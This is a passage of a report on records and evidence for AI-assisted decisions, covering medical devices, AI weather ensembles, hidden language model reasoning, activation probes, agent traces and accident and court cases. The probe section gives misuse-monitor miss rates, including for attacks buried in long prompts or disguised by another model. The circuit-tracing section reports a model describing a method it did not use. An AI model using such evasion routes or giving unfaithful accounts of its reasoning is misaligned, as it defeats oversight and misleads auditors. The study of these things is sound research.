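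Only 18 of the 519 analysed summaries (3.5%) described any way of explaining an output, usually a heat map or a highlighted region. Another 43 (8.3%) described something that would help with traceability, such as version control, audit documents or logging. The discarded summaries covered neither subject, so the shares of all 1,105 summaries are 1.6% and 3.9%. Disclosure did not clearly improve over the five years. Pathology was an exception, with evidence of traceability in 60% of its analysed summaries.

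The review counted uncertainty estimates under "robustness", together with stress tests, missing data and repeated measurements. It found at least one of these in 57.6% of the analysed summaries, so it cannot show how many devices report their uncertainty about individual patients. According to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), the FDA requires confidence intervals with a device's performance figures. Such an interval might show that a tool finds between 88% and 94% of tumours, but it doesn't show whether a particular scan is unlike the tool's training data.

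Basic performance figures are also often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined 691 devices that the FDA had authorised by July 2023. Only 24% of the summaries gave the sensitivity, 46.7% did not report the study design, and six devices had data from a randomised trial. Thirty-six devices (5.2%) had adverse-event reports, which included 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Manufacturers had recalled 40 devices (5.8%), some several times. The low numbers of reports and recalls may mean that most devices are safe, or that staff seldom recognise and report an AI error. Nobody can calculate an adverse-event rate from these reports without knowing how often hospitals used each device.

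The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the updates they may make to a device once it is on the market and the tests for each, much like COMPOSER's plan for retraining. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found such plans in only 16.7% of the summaries for the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

These reviews measure what manufacturers disclose, so they may miss an explanation screen or a detailed log that a device's public summary omits. Hospitals can ask the manufacturer privately, but patients and outside researchers cannot, and nobody outside the company has checked a feature that goes unmentioned. For most authorised devices, the public evidence does not support placing explanation, uncertainty for individual patients or logging beyond the "available tool" stage.

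### Weather forecasts that face the outcome every day

Weather services have long quantified the uncertainty in their forecasts. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which supplies forecasts to dozens of countries, has run an ensemble since 1992, starting a physical model of the atmosphere many times from slightly different conditions. If 40 of 50 runs bring heavy rain to a city on Thursday, forecasters can put the chance at about 80%.

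On 1 July 2025, ECMWF began running an AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, operationally alongside the physical one. A neural network trained on decades of past weather produces each forecast in steps of six hours, up to 15 days ahead. A network trained to make the single most accurate forecast learns to predict a smooth average, and starting it from different conditions tends to give too little spread. ECMWF therefore adds random noise inside the network for each run and trains it with a score that rewards the right amount of disagreement, a variant of the continuous ranked probability score:

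$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i-x_j|$$

Here *M* is the number of runs, *x_i* is the forecast of run *i* and *y* is the observed value. The first term is the average error of the runs, and the second lowers the score as the spread between them grows. Lower scores are better. Suppose three runs forecast tomorrow's temperature and the thermometer then reads 13°C.

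| Three forecasts | Average error | Credit for spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10, 12, 14 | 1.67 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| 6, 12, 18 | 4.33 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

All three ensembles average 12°C. The middle one scores best because its spread matches the size of the error. If the temperature had been exactly 12°C, the first would have scored best, so over many days the network does best by spreading its runs only as much as the weather is uncertain.

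When ECMWF launched its AI ensemble, it reported improvements of up to 20% over the physical ensemble on some measures, including surface temperature. The AI ensemble had a coarser grid, with points about 31 km apart instead of 9 km. The US weather agency, NOAA, followed in December 2025 with an AI ensemble of 31 runs and another that combines those runs with its physical forecasts. Both agencies issue these forecasts every day and make them public, so the ensembles are in routine use.

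Meteorologists check the spread in two main ways. First, they compare the typical distance of the runs from their average with the typical error of that average over many forecasts. The two should match. If the runs usually differ from the average by 1 degree and the average is usually wrong by 2, the ensemble is overconfident. Second, they sort the runs from lowest to highest and note where the observed value falls. With 50 runs there are 51 possible positions, and in a reliable ensemble each is equally likely, by the same argument that gives conformal prediction its coverage. The observed value should therefore fall outside the range of the runs about 4% of the time (2 in 51). If it falls outside 15% of the time, the spread is too narrow.

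These checks need many outcomes, and weather forecasting has them. ECMWF's system starts a new forecast four times a day, and thousands of weather stations, along with balloons and satellites, soon record what happened. Neighbouring stations often share the same errors, so there are fewer independent pieces of evidence than readings, but a fault in the spread can still show up within weeks.

### How the wait for outcomes shapes each practice

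The systems in this comparison differ greatly in how long their operators wait to learn whether an output was right.

| Practice | Time until the outcome is visible | Stage of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of AI weather ensembles | 6 hours to 15 days | Routine use at ECMWF and NOAA |
| Withheld sepsis scores (COMPOSER) | Hours to days | Routine use in one health system |
| AI scores that direct mammogram reading | Weeks for cancers found, about two years for those missed | Routine use at German sites and reportedly in Swedish regions, pilot in England |
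| No credit score for people with thin records | About two years, and only for those who get a loan | Routine use |
| Reason codes for refused credit | No outcome shows whether a reason was right | Routine use |
| Shapley-type reasons for refused credit | No outcome shows whether a reason was right | Available tool |

The wait for outcomes is more closely related to the quality of the checking than to the last column, because practices become routine for many reasons, including legal duties. ECMWF can compare the spread of its forecasts with new outcomes every day, and COMPOSER's team can review its alarms every few weeks. In MASAI, follow-up of women screened by December 2022 took until the end of 2025, and by then a newer version of the software was available.

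Weather forecasts are also easier to check because the weather happens whatever the forecast was, and everyone can observe it. A bank never sees how refused applicants would have repaid. A successful sepsis alert can look false, because a patient who gets antibiotics early may never become ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. Faster outcomes alone would not solve either problem. A lender could approve a small random sample of applicants just below its threshold and track their repayment, at the cost of some defaults.

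Explanations can't be tested this way, even later, because nothing that happens afterward shows whether missed payments were the main reason for a score. This may partly explain why reason codes have been routine for decades, yet there are no public figures on how often they are right. To produce such figures, lenders would have to run controlled tests, like those described earlier, on a sample of the applications they refused.

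Even meteorologists have little evidence about rare events. If a valley floods once in fifty years, they get few chances to check their flood forecasts there, however often the system runs. Lenders deal with more common events and can see some signs of trouble without waiting two years, because a borrower's first missed payment can appear within a month or two. If borrowers with a given score start missing more early payments than in previous years, the bank can send a wider range of cases to an officer long before the defaults arrive.

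## Language models and agents in use

A bank that uses a supplier's language model to read applicants' employment contracts cannot inspect every part of the model or rerun it on its own. It sends each contract to the supplier's servers, and its record of how the model reached an answer can contain only what the supplier sends back. By contrast, COMPOSER's developers can inspect every part of their sepsis model, and ECMWF can rerun its own forecasts.

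### What comes back with an answer

Suppose the bank asks a model when an applicant's contract ends and gets the answer "31 March". Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the full text from customers.

Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The bank can request a summary written by a different model, but current models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 don't return one by default. The response also includes an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the bank sends back unchanged to continue the conversation. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not help, because several current models may refuse.

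OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, but this copy predates GPT-6. *gpt 6 astra*, a post by LiteLLM, whose software connects customers to many suppliers, reports that GPT-6 Astra's interface behaves like that of the GPT-5 reasoning models. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists an encrypted signature for every reasoning step and a summary that may be empty.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
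|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning in readable form | No | No | No |
| Summary of the reasoning | On request for current models | On request | On request, may be empty |
| Encrypted copy | Whenever the model reasons | On request | With every reasoning step |

Written reasoning often leaves out what influenced an answer, as the hint tests showed, and a summary can lose more. If one line in two hundred mentions a branch manager's email, the second model may leave it out. The summary may also be missing altogether. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a reply that appears to come from the company's staff confirms that the older o3 models sometimes omitted summaries, particularly when the request included tools. A model with tools can act as well as answer, so these are the summaries an auditor would need most.

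The bank can store the encrypted copy for years, but only the supplier can read it. The guides describe the copy as a way to continue a conversation. A bank that wants to use it as evidence would need a separate agreement with the supplier. The bank could instead use an open-weight model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how operators can return the full reasoning of its open-weight model, and notes that OpenAI's hosted models will not offer this for now.

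The usage record is more dependable but contains much less information. In one example in OpenAI's guide, the customer is billed for 1,186 output tokens but can read only 162 of them, because the other 1,024 are reasoning tokens.

Suppliers can also attach citations to an answer, either links to web pages or the position of a passage in a document the customer provided. If the answer says a contract ends on 31 March, an officer can open the cited clause and check the date, which is far easier than judging a summary of the model's reasoning. But a correct citation doesn't show that the model took into account an amendment on the last page extending the contract to December.

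Token probabilities, which take the least computation of the confidence measures described earlier, are disappearing from the newest models. The evidence comes from users rather than official documentation. According to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another forum thread, OpenAI's reasoning models do not support them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who wanted them as a confidence signal for classification reports getting them only with reasoning switched off, and losing them again when requesting the reply in a fixed format. A bank would normally want a contract's end date in such a format.

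### Routing answers by confidence

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a working demonstration of what a bank could do with these probabilities. It applies conformal prediction to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, and sends a question to a person whenever more than one answer is plausible. The questions come from a public exam set on econometrics, marketing, management and sociology. AWS calibrated the method on 306 of them with a target coverage of 90%. The resulting prediction sets include every answer to which the model assigns a probability of at least 15%.

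In the first test batch, the system answered 59% of the questions itself and got 94% of those right. It sent the other 41% to a person, although the model's top answer was right for 60% of them. On its own, the model would have made about 20 errors per 100 questions. Routing catches 16 or 17 of these and leaves 3 or 4, but a person has to review 41 questions.

When AWS added 40 difficult questions to the last batch, the share sent to people rose to 59%, and the average set grew from about 1.7 answers to 2.3. AWS presents this growth as a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. However, it had picked the difficult questions because the model was least confident about them, so larger sets were almost certain. A fairer test would use questions that are hard for some other reason and check whether the sets still grow. The kidney disease models described earlier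 failed this test, giving small prediction sets to patients they could not assess.

AWS suggests the same design for credit ratings and insurance claims but names no customer that uses it. Evidence from medicine is also thin. *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation* (Zhang, Yue and He, 2026) describes a system, developed with a Beijing hospital, in which several agents interpret heart ultrasound scans. In one example, the system reports a suspected heart defect in a newborn with a confidence of only 0.72 because blood-flow measurements are missing. The paper classifies the kinds of uncertainty such a system faces and proposes tracking each from detection to resolution. Its examples illustrate this scheme but don't measure how often clinicians received a useful warning.

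There is little public evidence that banks or hospitals withhold a language model's answers when its confidence is low, though some may do so without publishing it. The method is available, but customers of the newest hosted models may not have access to the model's probabilities. They could instead estimate confidence by comparing repeated answers or asking the model how sure it is.

### Probes that read a model's internal state

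The supplier has access to much more than the text. For each token, a language model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, that determine what it writes next. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind computes

$$p_t=\sigma(w^\top x_t+b)$$

Here *x_t* is the list of activations at token *t*, and the probe learns the list of weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. The function *σ* converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. A probe trained on harmful and harmless requests, for instance, gives a running score for harm while the model is still reading or writing.

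Probes add little computation because they read activations the model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe reading every layer of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running even a small second model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

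The published production cases concern misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts. A simple probe that averages the scores of all tokens missed 99% of the attacks placed in very long prompts, because a few dozen harmful tokens among 900,000 barely change the average. The selected design, which averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, missed 3%. The table compares its other error rates with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, used as the monitor.

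| Error on test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks disguised by another model | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Even so, a false alarm rate of 0.7% would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore combine the two monitors, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to Flash. This combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much.

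Anthropic's system for blocking help with weapons of mass destruction also has two stages. A probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier, and the final score combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic as a trial, throughout December 2025. Out of every million exchanges, the probe passed on about 55,000, and the full system flagged about 500 for refusal. The system needed roughly a fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that checks every exchange. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

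These two cases are often cited as proof that probes are in production, for example in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026). Google reports that its findings informed the probes now running in Gemini products, but its error rates come from test sets, and it gives no usage figures. Anthropic gives figures from real traffic, but a flag rate does not show how many harmful exchanges the system missed or how many of the 500 were harmless. Anthropic's month of data is solid evidence of a pilot, but the evidence for routine use at either company is that company's own statement.

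More recent work aims to make the second model unnecessary. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a probe with a memory of earlier tokens for a model from Reflection AI. With both monitors set to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in recorded agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model that read the text. With one extra graphics processor and 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output speed by 0.6%. Another language model supplied the labels for training and testing, so the detection rates partly measure agreement with that model.

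Organisations that run open-weight models can now add probes themselves, using free software presented in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026). The operator can set a probe to stop the model before its next token or to run in the background without slowing the reply, and can choose whether the model stops or continues if the probe takes too long. With vLLM, a common server program, the model usually emits at least one more token after the alarm. The software includes no trained probes, and suitable training data are scarce. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) notes that developers almost always train on synthetic examples, which may differ from what customers write. Server load makes it difficult to replay an answer exactly, but it seems to be less of a problem for probes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* reports that, for a fixed prompt, the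 768 probes trained for the study still worked when the batch size or numerical precision changed.

A bank that rents a closed model cannot attach a probe to it, because the bank never receives the model's activations. A misuse score also wouldn't help the bank's loan officer. Checking whether "31 March" is likely to be wrong would require training and testing a different probe, and even that probe would give a score without explaining it.

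### Circuit tracing

Anthropic researchers introduced circuit tracing in March 2025 to follow the steps a model takes to reach a particular answer. They first train a more readable substitute for parts of the network, built from features that each respond to a recognisable idea, such as "a number ending in 9". For a given prompt, software then draws a graph showing which features influenced other features and the answer. Researchers test the graph by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

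In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel routes, one roughly estimating the sum and the other working out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the school method of carrying the one. If a bank had stored that explanation, its record would have been false even though the sum was right.

Interpreting a graph takes far more effort than using a probe. Anthropic reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of tens of words. An employment contract runs to thousands of words. Anthropic also reported that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. The graph also describes the substitute model, which can differ from the original.

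Anthropic released circuit-tracing tools for small open models in May 2025, so researchers can now use the method. These published results include no case where it was used on live decisions. Its most realistic near-term use is by a supplier investigating a serious error that it can reproduce with a short prompt.

### Traces of what an agent did

The bank has more control over its records when it builds an agent around the rented model, because the agent's tools run on the bank's own computers. A trace is a record of one run of the agent, and each step in the trace points to the larger step it belongs to. The trace for an agent that checks an applicant's income might look like this.

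| Step | Part of | What the trace records |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent run | – | Application 48,213, 68 seconds in total |
| 2. Tool call: fetch contract | 1 | File name, 0.4 seconds, success |
| 3. Second agent: read contract | 1 | 9 seconds, finished |
| 4. Model call | 3 | Model requested, model that answered, 7,900 tokens in, 610 out |
| 5. Approval | 1 | Officer 117, approved after 52 seconds |
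| 6. Tool call: update credit file | 1 | Field "contract end", success |

The nesting lets a reviewer who finds a wrong date in the credit file trace it from step 6 back to the model call that produced it. Without the nesting, the six entries would be mixed in with thousands from other runs.

OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports its activity, has drafted conventions for such traces, with standard names for the type of operation, the supplier, the token counts and the reason a reply ended. The conventions also list the model requested separately from the one that answered, which helps reveal when a supplier has switched versions without notice. In late 2025 the project still labelled them as in development, and its list of operations had no entry for human approval. Developers had to define that step themselves, so an auditor may find it under a different name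 at each bank.

Large providers also keep audit logs, but these mostly cover access. In 2025, Amazon's CloudTrail recorded who called a model and when, but customers had to switch on a separate service to store the prompts and replies. OpenAI's audit log for organisations covered administrative actions such as creating an access key. A bank that assumes its cloud provider keeps everything may discover after a complaint that it has the time of the call but not the prompt or reply.

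Traces have similar gaps. OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out the text of prompts and replies unless the developer opts in, because that text may contain personal data. Operators of busy systems often keep only a sample of traces to save storage. A sample is reasonable for finding slow servers, but it doesn't help an applicant whose run was left out. A tool can also report "success" after changing the wrong field, and the approval in step 5 doesn't show that the officer opened the contract.

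The most important gap in an agent's trace is that it can't show what influenced the answer. If the agent retrieved five documents, the trace can list all five, but it can't show which of them changed the answer.

### What the Singapore consensus asks for

In May 2026, Singapore brought together scientists, officials and company staff to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting consensus had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report set out ten principles for agents. One of them, auditability, requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during a run and afterwards.

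The report recommends that agent developers log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs should also cover the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information affected its decisions. Developers should also give users a way to see what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs against alteration and set up alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software has to keep their records consistent.

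A related principle is that each agent should have its own verifiable identifier, with credentials that expire and that it cannot pass on. In the bank's trace, step 6 would then show that an agent updated the file on behalf of Officer 117. If the agent used the officer's login instead, the log would wrongly show that the officer made the update.

A bank can meet most of these requests with existing software, including hash chains to make changes detectable, but not the request for reasoning. Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the contributors, yet their companies give customers only summaries and encrypted copies of the reasoning. An agent developer who builds on these models can log the rejected plans only if they appear in a summary.

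The influence of retrieved information is even harder to record, because software cannot log it as it happens. The bank can estimate it by rerunning the request without one document, as with the branch manager's email, but this is practical only for disputed decisions.

The principles are recommendations, and the report acknowledges that the practices behind them vary in maturity. It also notes developers' concern that thorough logs, full of prompts and tool parameters, are valuable to attackers and need their own protection.

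### Why a complete log is not yet an evaluation

Good traces would let the bank easily count how often officers correct its agent, but that count would not necessarily be the agent's error rate. Lin and colleagues extend their warning about self-driving crash reports to operational data in general, even when the data are accurate. They describe four mismatches between such data and claims about a system's performance.

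The same mismatches would affect a comparison of two contract-reading agents. Suppose the first read 10,000 contracts and officers corrected 50 of its answers, while the second read 2,000 and officers corrected 40.

- The count may measure the wrong thing. A correction requires an officer to notice an error, so officers who approve everything make an agent look perfect.
- The opportunities for error differ. Correction rates of 0.5% and 2% are fairer than the raw counts, but only some contracts have an end date that is easy to misread.
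- The conditions differ. The first agent may handle permanent staff at large employers and the second freelancers.
- The recording differs. One log may count any edited field as a correction, and the other only rejected answers.

Lin and colleagues propose that evaluators write an "evaluation contract" before interpreting the data, stating the ability in question, the outcome used to measure it, the opportunities for that outcome to occur, the conditions of use, how the data are produced and what the system is compared with. They consider a study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars stronger evidence than raw crash reports, because it relates crashes to distance and compares them with a human benchmark. The study's result still depends on how well the benchmark matches the roads and conditions.

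Operational data are often all a deployer has, and they are useful for monitoring even without a perfect comparison. A jump in corrections from one week to the next is worth investigating whatever its cause, and the bank can notice it without a benchmark.

To support a claim about accuracy, the bank could add a small monthly evaluation to its normal work. Staff would read randomly chosen contracts, including ones that nobody questioned, without seeing the agent's answers. They would then compare their answers with the agent's, using the trace, which also records the model version and the documents retrieved. Sample size limits what this can prove about rare errors. If staff check 1,000 contracts and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30 wrong end dates in every 10,000 applications.

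## What accident investigations and court cases show about records

Investigators of a fatal crash or a disputed refusal cannot choose which case to examine or when, as a bank can when checking contracts. They also usually need the cooperation of the company or agency that holds the records.

### A pedestrian the software never recognised

On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's log.

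| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
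| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

To explain the wrong predictions, the investigators also needed to know how Uber had designed the software. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions, and it treated unknown objects as standing still. It also did not account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

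Uber's software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber told investigators it had added this delay because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, so the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The published figures are detailed enough for an outsider to calculate what an earlier response could have achieved. The car was about 74 metres from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. Stopping within the software's own limits would have taken a little over 40 metres, plus 20 for the one-second delay, so the car could have stopped if the software had recognised the danger then. The published table gives no confidence figure for any of the labels, but the changing labels were themselves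 a sign of uncertainty. Software that slowed the car after several changes in a second might have saved her.

Uber held nearly all of this evidence. It gave the investigators the data for the whole trip and, at their request, a playback of the sensor readings. Video from inside the car showed that the operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds.

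The forward camera made the street look darker than it was, so its video could not show what an attentive driver would have seen. A small communication delay left it unclear whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took the wheel. Despite these gaps, the board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

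### What Cruise showed its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision.

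Within hours, the car's data had established what happened. The dispute was about what Cruise had told officials. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said that Cruise had shown it a video that did not include the dragging, and suspended the company's permit on 24 October.

Cruise (2024) later released a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on what its staff had known and when. A 14-second video was available within minutes of the crash, but it ended before the dragging. The full 45-second video, from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system did not notify staff until 6:28, after uploading the rest of the car's data. By then an engineer had worked out from other data that the car had moved. More than 100 employees had learned of the dragging before the company briefed officials that day. The staff at those briefings planned to play the full video and answer questions,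 so they did not bring up the dragging themselves.

In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. A forensic review could not establish which video the staff had played to the DMV. Cruise's incident database recorded who had logged in but not which photographs they had opened.

Quinn Emanuel, working for Cruise and GM, examined more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 employees and contractors, but none of the officials. Smith (2024), in a commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not discuss GM's. The firm concluded that the evidence it had seen did not establish an intention to mislead regulators.

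That conclusion came into doubt in November 2024, when Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise had filed the report the day after the crash and left out the dragging. Prosecutors could prove the omission because the report was in writing, but there was no way to prove what had appeared on the DMV's screens.

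The state's utilities commission, which also licenses driverless taxis, made a similar complaint. InsideEVs reports that the commission accused Cruise of failing to disclose the dragging and providing no video of the collision. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer to watch the video. A dated email with the video attached would have settled whether Cruise had provided it.

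### The Tesla file that experts had to find

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he reached for a phone he had dropped. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, was switched on. The car hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a file of crash data to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it did not have the file. An expert working for the plaintiffs recovered traces of it from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its copy. The company denied hiding it on purpose.

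The plaintiffs used the data to argue that Autopilot had detected the obstacles ahead but not warned the driver. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the software's speed control. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. It is unclear from the verdict how much the recovered file mattered, because juries do not publish their reasoning.

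The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the judgment, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) summarises a business coalition's brief, which objects to the size of the award and to a legal duty to add non-standard safety features. Both briefs focus on liability and damages, so a reversal might leave the dispute over the file unresolved.

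Gaps in records can also be found without an accident. In 2025 a security researcher reported that Microsoft's Copilot, an office assistant, could read files without leaving a matching entry in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the fault but did not plan to notify customers.

### An outdated label in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, though other counts differ. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings.

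The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Pentagon's chief AI officer has described it as combining radar, satellite images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven also proposes which unit should strike a target and how.

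Most of what is publicly known about Maven's role in this strike comes from unnamed sources. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an investigation by Bloomberg, whose sources took part in the military's internal review. They said military records still labelled the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven recommended attacking it. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site.

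The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, years before the strike, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not exchange information. Satellite images also showed new walls and a separate entrance. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt the site's label unless they compared old and new images.

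Semafor's sources blamed people, and Bloomberg's described an AI recommendation. Both accounts can be true, because people failed to update the record and software may then have turned it into a recommendation within minutes. A log showing only that Maven's recommendation matched the database would not have revealed the mistake. A reviewer would also have needed to see when someone had last checked the entry.

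Outlook India reported in September that Palantir sees no evidence that its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in this conclusion, and outsiders cannot check it without the military's records.

The role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, is even less clear. The Decoder describes Claude as embedded in Maven, which suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive role in selecting the targets. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this strike. If a company cannot see how a military customer uses its model, its own records are not enough to reconstruct a decision.

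The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its findings. The head of US Central Command said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In October, Congressman Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections. The findings were still unreleased on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

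EconoTimes also quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, it is unclear whether that person examined the site or simply accepted Maven's recommendation. The published accounts do not establish who approved the strike, how long they reviewed it or what they saw.

### Benefits and credit cases that turned on reasons

Governments have lost lawsuits over benefits simply because they did not explain their decisions. In 2011, Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities, using a formula that it at first refused to disclose, calling it a trade secret. The notices gave the new amounts but did not explain why they had fallen. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that blocked the cuts until the state gave adequate notice. The following year, a judge ruled that the formula itself was unconstitutional.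 By then the plaintiffs had been able to examine the formula, and it turned out that, because of problems with the data, the state had discarded about two-thirds of the records it had collected to build it.

A Dutch court reached a similar result in 2020 over SyRI, a system that combined government data to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, so the court could not check whether the system avoided discrimination. The court struck down the legislation behind SyRI for violating the right to private life, without finding that the system had flagged the wrong people.

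Good records can also clear a lender. In 2019, customers complained that Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card, gave women lower credit limits than their husbands. New York's financial regulator examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could identify the factors behind each decision that customers had complained about. The regulator still criticised the bank's lack of transparency, because these customers had struggled to get the reasons themselves.

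In the Austrian phone contract case described earlier, as in the Idaho and Dutch cases, the organisation had a working system and lost because it would not explain what the system did. A lender with accurate scores can therefore lose a case if it cannot state its reasons.

### Missing fields, lost data and control of access

The table compares who held the most important evidence in each case and what made it hard to use.

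| Case | Who held the evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Uber | Minor gaps, because Uber handed over its data |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Cruise | Officials depended on Cruise's account, and no record showed which video they saw |
| Tesla, Key Largo | Tesla | The car deleted its copy, and Tesla said it had none |
| School in Minab | US military | An outdated entry, an unseen correction and unpublished findings |
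| Idaho care budgets | State of Idaho | No reasons in the notices, and a formula the state tried to keep secret |
| SyRI | Dutch government | Undisclosed risk model |
| Apple Card | Goldman Sachs | Customers could not get reasons that the regulator could |

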